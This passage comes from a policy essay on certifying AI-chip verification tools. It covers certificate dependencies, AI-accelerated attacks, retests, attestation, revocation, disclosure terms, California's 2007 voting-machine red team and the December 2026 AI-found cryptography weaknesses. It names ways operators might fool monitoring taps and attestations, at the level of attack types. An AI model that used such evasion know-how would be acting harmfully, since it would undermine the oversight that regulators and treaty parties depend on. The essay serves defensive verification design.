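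More thorough initial evaluation seems to help only partly. Products with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities (a correlation of −0.28), but there was no clear link between assurance level and the number of vulnerabilities.

### How certificates depend on one another

In a second study, *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) examined how a component's failure affects other products. They searched the documents of 5,394 certified products for the certificate numbers of other products and found 2,712 references. Two researchers labelled 400 of these by hand, according to whether the product reused the one it cited as a component or was a newer version of it. The team then trained a program to label the rest, with an error rate of roughly 10%.

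About 62% of smartcard products reused another certified component. In November 2023, 23% of all valid smartcard certificates depended on ten chips. The chip with the most dependants in the whole record was an Infineon model with the ROCA fault, and 77 other products relied on it directly or through another component.

To estimate how far a serious fault would spread, the researchers took groups of linked products and examined every reference to the most widely used product in each group. In 69% of the references, the newer product contained the whole of the older one, so a critical fault in the older product would probably affect the newer one too. Some of the newer products may never use the faulty function, though, and so might not be vulnerable. The researchers left out the largest group, with 707 products, because it was too big to check by hand.

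References can miss affected products as well. In June 2017, an Austrian notice about ROCA went to all EU member states and named two certified products. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues later followed the references from those two and found more than a hundred related certificates, but not the one for Estonia's identity card. That card used a different chip with the same software library, so they could find it only by searching for the library's version number. Estonia's government learned of the problem in early September, less than two months before an election in which citizens could vote online with the card.

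Outside smartcards and similar devices, fewer than 3% of certified products cited a reused component, but products can reuse components without citing them. Operating systems, for instance, contain a great deal of shared code, but little of it is certified, so no certificate number links the products that use it. AI servers are likely to have the same problem.

Germany and the Netherlands require makers to have the oldest certificate in these chains re-evaluated every 18 months. In the study, only 1% of new Dutch smartcard certificates relied on a certificate past this limit, compared with 19% in France, 23% in Germany and more than half in Spain. Some re-evaluations may not have been published, in which case the true figures would be lower. France's share had fallen to 4% for certificates issued since 2020.

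A certificate can remain in use after it expires. When a component's certificate was archived, active certificates for other products continued to rely on it for more than a year on average. Eight certificates for one network device relied on a smartcard with an archived certificate, and the latest was issued almost three years after the archiving. An expiry date therefore does little good unless someone tells the makers and users of every product that depends on the component that its certificate has expired.

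### Faster attackers

IFP states that AI cyber capabilities are doubling roughly every five months. The table shows how much they would grow over the periods discussed above at that rate and at half that rate.

| Period | Doublings at one every 5 months | Total growth | Total growth at half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel module's 11 months in the queue | 2.2 | about 5-fold | about 2-fold |
| 18 months between re-evaluations | 3.6 | about 12-fold | about 3.5-fold |
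| Five-year certificate | 12 | 4,096-fold | 64-fold |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. IFP gives the rate in a single sentence and doesn't define what doubles. A 4,096-fold rise in some measure of skill would not make a successful attack 4,096 times more likely. Nobody has observed the trend for long enough to extend it over five years with any confidence. The trend matters less for sealed enclosures, and makers can use the same models to find faults before attackers do. But even at half the rate, an evaluator's judgement of what attackers can do would be badly out of date by the end of a five-year certificate.

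The Common Criteria scoring system shows how this could change a result. The attack that scored 26 points in the earlier example needed an expert for four months, and a product vulnerable to it could still pass at the highest level. If an AI model cut the time to two weeks, the score would fall to 15 and the same product, unchanged, would fail at EAL5. If the model also let someone with moderate skills do the expert's work, the score would fall to 12 and the product would fail at EAL4 too.

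Companies can restrict access to their strongest models, but IFP estimates that Chinese models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only around eight months behind. That gives the makers of verification tools a short head start. A certification programme could use this time by testing every certified tool's firmware with each major new model as soon as the model is available, without waiting for the next evaluation.

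### Shorter certificates and retests

The simplest remedy is an earlier expiry date. Janovsky and colleagues put the cost of most Common Criteria evaluations in the hundreds of thousands of euros. If a verification system had ten separately certified components and each evaluation cost $300,000, renewing the certificates every five years would cost an average of $600,000 a year, and renewing them every 18 months would cost $2 million a year. The $50 levy suggested earlier would raise more than twice that amount.

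Time and people are harder to find than money. If an evaluation takes 11 months and the certificate lasts 18, the maker has to start the next evaluation seven months after being certified. The few people who can attack AI hardware would spend much of their time repeating work on products that hadn't changed.

Retests set off by particular events would use those people better. The programme could list the events in advance:

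- a firmware change in any part that the certificate covers
- a published attack on a component, a shared library or a similar product
- a new AI model that finds faults in the tool's software
- evidence of tampering at an operator's site
- a decision to replace an algorithm that the tool uses.

The events need a threshold, because new vulnerabilities appear constantly and most are harmless in any given product. Ukrop reports a talk in which Vincent Danen, who heads product security at Red Hat, argued that makers should concentrate on vulnerabilities that would do serious harm and that attackers are likely to exploit. This is sensible, though Red Hat would benefit from having fewer patches to make. For AI verification, someone other than the maker should judge how likely exploitation is, and should assume that the attacker owns the machine.

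Retests triggered by an event work only if somebody notices the event, and a state that has found a fault may keep quiet about it, so certificates still need an expiry date. An 18-month limit would be a reasonable compromise, with a short re-evaluation for unchanged products and a full one by a new team every third time.

### Tying the certificate to the running version

Attestation can show whether the operator is running the certified version today, which a paper certificate can't. The certification body would publish a signed list of measurements for the firmware versions that have passed. Whenever a chip attested, the relying party would compare its measurements with this list as well as with the maker's. If the operator had gone back to an old version or installed a new one before it was certified, the difference would show up at the next check.

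The same check could cover settings. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) cites a sales engineer at one manufacturer who said that over 90% of customers who buy its FIPS-certified key-storage hardware run it with the certified mode switched off. This is one person's estimate about one company, but a regulator that saw only the certificates could not tell which mode customers were using.

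Nvidia already compares measurements with its own reference values, so the technical change would be fairly small on chips that support attestation. But the method relies on the signing key staying secret, and it can't cover seals, cables or landmark servers. Inspectors would have to check those in person or by other means.

### Proofs that a computer can check again

Mathematical proofs offer a much faster way to renew part of a software certificate. The parties first agree on a property the program must have, such as never reading memory it shouldn't. Someone then writes a proof that the code has this property, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. After a patch, the maker runs the checker on the new code. If the old proof no longer works, the maker has to repair either the proof or the patch. The relying party can repeat the check itself, so it doesn't need to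 trust whoever wrote the proof.

Until recently, formal verification took too much work to be practical for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude first had to patch bugs it found in some of them. If a model can also repair a proof after each patch, renewing a certificate might take days, which would remove much of the patching dilemma for the properties the proof covers.

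But those properties are narrow. One result is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover longer inputs or multi-threaded programs. A location tool could satisfy a proof of this kind and still report the wrong country. Such a proof also wouldn't reveal a timing leak like those in TPM-Fail and EUCLEAK, or a fault in the chip that runs the code.

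NIST has automated the algorithm tests in FIPS 140 validation since June 2020, and makers now get those results almost at once, according to Řezník and Švenda. The rest of the validation stayed slow. Proofs could likewise renew the software part of a certificate after every patch, but a red team would still have to retest the hardware and look for attacks that the agreed properties don't cover.

### Revocation during a live agreement

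When a certified tool is found to be broken, relying parties need to know quickly that its certificate no longer holds. Janovsky and colleagues recommend an automatic status check, like the one browsers use to check whether a website's security certificate is still valid. They also want certification bodies to explain why a certificate has ended. They found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year. Only two of those products had a publicly known vulnerability, so outsiders can only guess why the rest had such short validity periods.

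A withdrawn certificate can also be reissued with a narrower scope. The later study found that some makers responded to a vulnerability this way, without repairing the product. Narrowing the scope may be the only option if the component can't be updated, but a relying party that saw only the new certificate would think the problem had been fixed. The public record should show the old scope next to the new one.

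Suddenly revoking a certificate can also endanger a treaty between two countries. If a certification body withdrew the certificate for a network tap installed in both countries, neither government could fully trust its main source of evidence until engineers had replaced or repaired thousands of units. Until then, either government would have an excuse to leave the treaty and a chance to cheat. The body might therefore hesitate to revoke a certificate it knew was wrong.

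The parties can reduce that pressure by agreeing beforehand what happens when a tool fails. If the fault lets an operator cheat, the taps should usually stay on while inspectors visit more often. A tap that normally catches 90% of violations might catch only 40% once operators know about the fault, but switching it off would reduce that to zero. The tap's status would change to "under repair", with a deadline, and the parties would not accept a clean report as proof of compliance in the meantime.

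If the fault lets an inspector spy on the operator, leaving the tap on could leak model weights that the operator can never get back. The operator should then have the right to disconnect the tap immediately, provided it either stops the work the tap was monitoring or lets inspectors watch the machines in person until a repaired tap is in place.

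## What to publish and when

When someone finds a fault in a verification tool already in use, somebody has to decide whom to tell first and how much to tell them. A smaller version of this decision follows every evaluation, because the laboratory always learns more about a product than the public documents contain.

### What the public can read today

Under Common Criteria, the laboratory's technical report normally stays confidential. A reader can learn from the certification report and the security target which version the laboratory examined, what the maker claimed for it, which attacks the maker put out of scope and how strong an attacker the evaluators assumed. The certification report summarises the tests, but in too little detail for an outsider to repeat them or see which attacks came close. An attack that worked but scored above the pass mark might appear only in the confidential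 report.

Each FIPS 140 certificate comes with a Security Policy, a public document in which the maker describes the module and how to use it. The laboratory's report goes to the government reviewers. In 2026, NIST's public list showed that dealing with reviewers' comments on a security module in Amazon's servers took about three weeks, but it did not show what the comments were.

Security Policies are more useful read together than one at a time. Unmitigated Risk found the same boot programs and update software in many certified products, which nobody could notice from a single certificate. But the policies don't show how a maker has altered that software. Makers of key-storage hardware rarely release their firmware, and often encrypt it with one key for a whole product line. An attacker who recovers that key can see more of the code than customers and independent researchers can.

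A relying party can therefore judge from the public documents whether a certificate covers the right thing, but not how hard anyone tried to break the certified product. A regulator that makes a tool compulsory could insist on seeing the confidential report as well. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits of AI companies, in which the public gets a summary or redacted report, and company boards and, in some cases, regulators get the full one. This would work for the US Commerce Department, but less well for a treaty between rivals, because each side's confidential reports would go to the other side's regulator.

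### Reasons to publish and reasons to wait

Publication lets other people repeat a test, which is the main check on a laboratory that searched too little. It also makes bad results harder to hide. Suppose a flawed tool has a 50% chance of passing any one red-team test without a serious finding. A maker that commissions four independent tests and publishes only the best result has a 94% chance of having a clean report to show customers.

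Rivals benefit most from a shared public record, because neither has to trust the other's summary. For this reason, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes open-source verification hardware, so that third parties can confirm that it works as expected and contains no backdoor for surveillance or control.

The case for secrecy is strongest while a fault remains unrepaired, since a detailed report would help anyone who wants to cheat. Even after a repair, the report could still help an operator that has kept the old version running. If everything a maker gave the testers were published, including trade secrets, the maker would give them as little as possible. Brundage and colleagues add that many security details need expert interpretation, so publishing them would not be enough for most readers to judge how much to trust a system.

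Disclosing a fault separately from the method for exploiting it would avoid much of the conflict over publication. Relying parties urgently need to know that a tool is unreliable and which versions have the fault. They can usually wait for the method, which is what a cheat needs. Naming the faulty part still tells a skilled attacker where to look, but leaving a regulator unaware of the fault is usually worse, because the regulator will keep accepting false reports.

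### Designs that stay secure when published

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Cryptographers have since extended this principle to systems in general, holding that security should depend on a key that users can easily change, because the design will eventually leak.

A network tap can follow the principle quite closely. The parties can publish how many recorded items the verifier will re-run and the odds that these will include a false one. An operator might respond by cheating on a smaller scale, but published odds also let the other side decide how much undetected cheating it can tolerate. The important secret is which items the verifier will pick, because an operator who knew in advance could make sure those items were accurate and escape detection. The verifier can prevent this by choosing only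 after the tap has recorded the traffic.

Physical protection is more difficult because engineers can replace a leaked key but can't easily move the sensors inside thousands of sealed boxes. Someone with the drawings doesn't have to work out where the sensors are and can practise on spare units.

Still, keeping the drawings secret probably only delays an attacker, because an operator with 10,000 chips can sacrifice a few enclosures to see what is inside. The programme should therefore give its red team the drawings and publish how the enclosure held up against people who had them. Any secrets should differ from one unit to the next. For example, each enclosure could have a random surface pattern that an inspector photographs before installation, so that learning to open one enclosure doesn't give an attacker a matching replacement for another. If an enclosure depends on a secret layout, the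 certificate should state this.

Petrie and Aarne describe a related compromise for chips. Building the verification hardware deep into an AI chip would make it harder to disable, but also harder for outsiders to audit. The chip's maker would also want to protect the rest of the design. Petrie and Aarne suggest confining the "guarantee processor" to its own blocks on the chip, so that the maker could publish the design of those blocks and keep the rest private.

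### California's review of its voting machines

California dealt with most of these questions in 2007, when Secretary of State Debra Bowen reopened the approval of voting machines that counties were already using. The California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review* page collects the reports, plans and decisions.

Bowen published draft criteria for comment in March. Government Technology's *California Unveils Details On Top to Bottom Review* describes the agreement that followed, under which the University of California would start work in mid-May and finish in late July. The university recruited specialists from its own campuses, other universities and private companies. They examined systems made by Premier Election Solutions (formerly Diebold), Hart InterCivic and Sequoia.

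For each system, one team read the source code, another attacked the machines, and a third reviewed the documents, including reports from the laboratories that had tested the system earlier. Another team checked whether voters with disabilities could use the machines. Because the review covered the laboratory reports, it gave outsiders a second opinion on work that certification schemes usually keep confidential.

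*Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) describes red teams that had to try to compromise the systems without assuming that makers, the state or counties had any procedures to make up for weaknesses. Under those conditions, they compromised all three systems.

The state put the red-team reports on its website about six months before the presidential primary in February 2008. It also published the contract, the red-team protocol, the testers' qualifications and the security plans for each part of the work. David Wagner, who led the source-code review, contributed a statement on protecting security-sensitive information. Outsiders could therefore read the rules for handling the makers' secrets without seeing the secrets.

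The review ended on 27 July, the state held a public hearing on 30 July, and Bowen announced her decisions on 3 August. All three makers submitted written comments, as did counties and campaign groups. Critics called the red-team tests "unrealistic". *More on the California Voting Machine Review* quotes a reply from Matt Blaze, one of the source-code reviewers, who said the newly released code reports answered this criticism. In his view, the attackers had succeeded because the machines' built-in security didn't work properly, not because they had "cheated".

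The criticism is somewhat reasonable for a polling station, where election officials guard the machines and have no reason to help an attacker. It would be much less so for an AI verification tool in the operator's own building. Bishop also complained, on different grounds, that the teams had too little time. The short time doesn't weaken the finding that the machines could be broken, but if the teams had found no flaws, that result would have been hard to interpret.

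Bowen withdrew approval from the three systems and then approved them again with extra conditions, according to ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security*. She could be strict because paper ballots were already common. She told Government Technology that at least two-thirds of the 8.9 million people who voted the previous November had used a paper absentee ballot or a paper ballot read by a scanner. A regulator with no second source of evidence about AI chips would find it much harder to suspend a verification tool.

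The state revised the conditions several times, the last time in October 2009. It published marked-up copies alongside the new versions so that anyone could see what had changed. An AI verification programme could do the same at almost no cost.

The state was slow to publish one part of the review, the documentation reports. *Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System* (Hoke and Kettyle, 2007) is dated 20 July. *Only Three-Quarters Of the Review Reports Have Been Released* (Gideon, 2007) reports that more than seven weeks later, the state still hadn't released the documentation reports, and its press office said it didn't know when it would. The reports eventually appeared, but long after Bowen had made her decisions, and the unexplained delay led Gideon to ask whether she was hiding something. A fixed release date, or a published reason for missing it, would have prevented that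 suspicion.

### Rules agreed before the test

The best time to agree on publication is before anyone knows the result. Once a red team finds something embarrassing, the maker has a reason to argue for delay and the testers have a reason to oppose it. Brundage and colleagues report that AI companies can often influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their private information.

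The testbed that Lucid Computing is setting up follows this approach. In its project description, Lucid names several types of attack that the red team will try, such as false attestations, manipulated power readings and hidden network channels, but doesn't explain how to carry them out. Reports on failed attacks could use the same level of detail.

The description sets no deadline for repairs, though, and doesn't identify who may delay a report. Lucid plans to publish the protocol "as actually run" by the end of the project. It should also publish the agreed version at the start, so that outsiders can check whether anyone changed the rules along the way.

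The table lists suggested terms for a protocol covering AI verification tools. The periods are starting points for negotiation, since no published trial shows which ones work best.

| Question | Suggested term |
|---|---|
| Which tests must the programme report? | It lists every test publicly before the test starts, and later posts an outcome for each, including abandoned ones |
| Who controls the wording? | The testers do. The maker gets 14 days to correct factual errors and may publish a reply |
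| When do relying parties hear about a serious fault? | Within three days of confirmation, with the affected versions but not the method |
| When does the method become public? | After 90 days, or once operators have installed the repair, if that is sooner |
| Who may delay it? | A panel that neither the maker nor any one government controls, for 30 days at a time, with a public notice of each delay |
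| What if the testers found nothing? | They publish who tested the tool, for how long, with what access, which types of attack they tried and how many planted faults they found |

The 14 days follow the principle in Brundage and colleagues' proposal, which gives companies a structured chance to correct errors without letting them influence the conclusions. A maker could still use the time to lobby the testers, so the programme should record every change the maker requests.

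Faults in a chip's circuits need an exception to the 90-day rule, because no update can remove them. Publishing the method would help every operator that owns the chip exploit the fault. But if the method stayed secret forever, relying parties couldn't check that the fault is real. The programme can instead end the certificate for those chips as soon as it confirms the fault, then withhold the method until operators have replaced the chips or inspectors have put another check in place. By then, nobody should be treating the chips' reports as proof.

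A clean result needs the most careful wording, because "the red team found no serious faults" could describe a year's work by six experts with the design documents or a week's work by two people without them. California's reviewers, who had a short schedule, would have faced this difficulty if they had found nothing.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A much larger disclosure problem is now under way. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

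The findings matter for AI verification because an attestation is only as reliable as its digital signature. Only a small group knows the details, so an export control agency outside that group can't tell whether the signatures on its GPU reports use one of the weakened algorithms.

Anthropic had been far more open about earlier results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. The company seems to publish attacks unless people depend on the broken design. That rule is sensible, and it is a strong argument for attacking verification tools now, while many are still prototypes and testers can publish nearly everything.

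Secrecy was hard to maintain. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer. Rumours then spread for about ten days before the official warning on 2 December. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and that the rumours confused a mathematical breakthrough with a break in a working system. She is right about that distinction, but the official warning didn't name any algorithms either, so users could not find out whether their own systems were affected, and the price of bitcoin fell sharply. A similarly vague warning about "some verification tools" would force regulators to distrust all of them.

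The government has gone beyond delaying publication. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had. The sources also said the agency is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and to have the right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements.

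Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was correct to claim decisions about "who sees what when".

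The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the laboratories' work, and a pause would limit the number of discoveries there are to steal. But it wouldn't stop China from making the same discoveries independently. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind, while IFP's estimate was about eight months. If those gaps also apply to cryptography, Chinese researchers could match what the American companies knew on 5 December between March and August 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, but Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Defenders therefore need to know soon which systems to fix first, and a long pause would make that harder to work out.

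The proposed restrictions could also interfere with testing. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Anthropic and OpenAI are already strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. A Norwegian red team examining the signatures on a GPU's attestations might find that the best commercial models refuse to help. Any restrictions should include a way to approve such teams, and that shouldn't depend on nationality alone.

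### When only one government knows the fault

A close ally can expect to learn of a discovery like this through classified channels. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about it from the United States that way, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He declined to name them, and said that questions about why the details were secret were "for NSA". Confirmation from a second government is useful evidence, but it would be stronger if the centre had made clear whether its own experts had checked the mathematics.

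Malaysia or China would have less information. If a warning about ordinary encryption lacks details, they can still respond sensibly by moving to the post-quantum standards. But a verification tool may have its signature algorithm built into the hardware, so they might have no quick replacement. Until they knew more, it would be cautious to stop treating that tool's clean reports as proof and to send more inspectors. However, if a vague warning always had this effect, a government could disrupt an agreement just by issuing one. Foreign relying parties should therefore ask for evidence that the fault exists.

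A foreign government can sometimes get evidence of a break without learning the method. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack was very easy to check, because it ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and its finders could share the code. Sharing code reveals the method, so the government could instead set a challenge that need not reveal it. It could create a new key pair, keep the secret half, and ask the finder to sign a message that only the holder of that half should be able to sign. A valid signature would be convincing evidence of a break.

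This works only if the attack is practical to carry out. VandeHei reports that the American companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* points out that attacks that only speed up a difficult calculation are harder to check. Computer-checked proofs help, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem describes the real problem. Foreign experts would need to read the argument, which the finder wants to withhold. A neutral team trusted by both governments might be the only solution.

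Governments could also make it harder to lie about dates. When an agency confirms a fault, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its full report, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would change if anyone altered a word. If the report later became public, other countries could check that the agency had written it by the time it published the fingerprint. The fingerprint wouldn't show whether the agency had known earlier, but it would be an improvement, since outsiders now have no dates at all.

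A treaty should specify who learns of a fault first, and the order should depend on whom the fault helps. If it lets operators cheat, telling the operator's government before the inspectors would give that government time to exploit it. If it lets inspectors steal model weights, telling the inspectors first would give them time to do so. When the United States and China both operate and inspect the same equipment, the testing body should give both the same information at the same time. For export controls, where only the United States inspects, the Commerce Department should hear first about faults that help smugglers, and operators should hear first about faults that expose their data.
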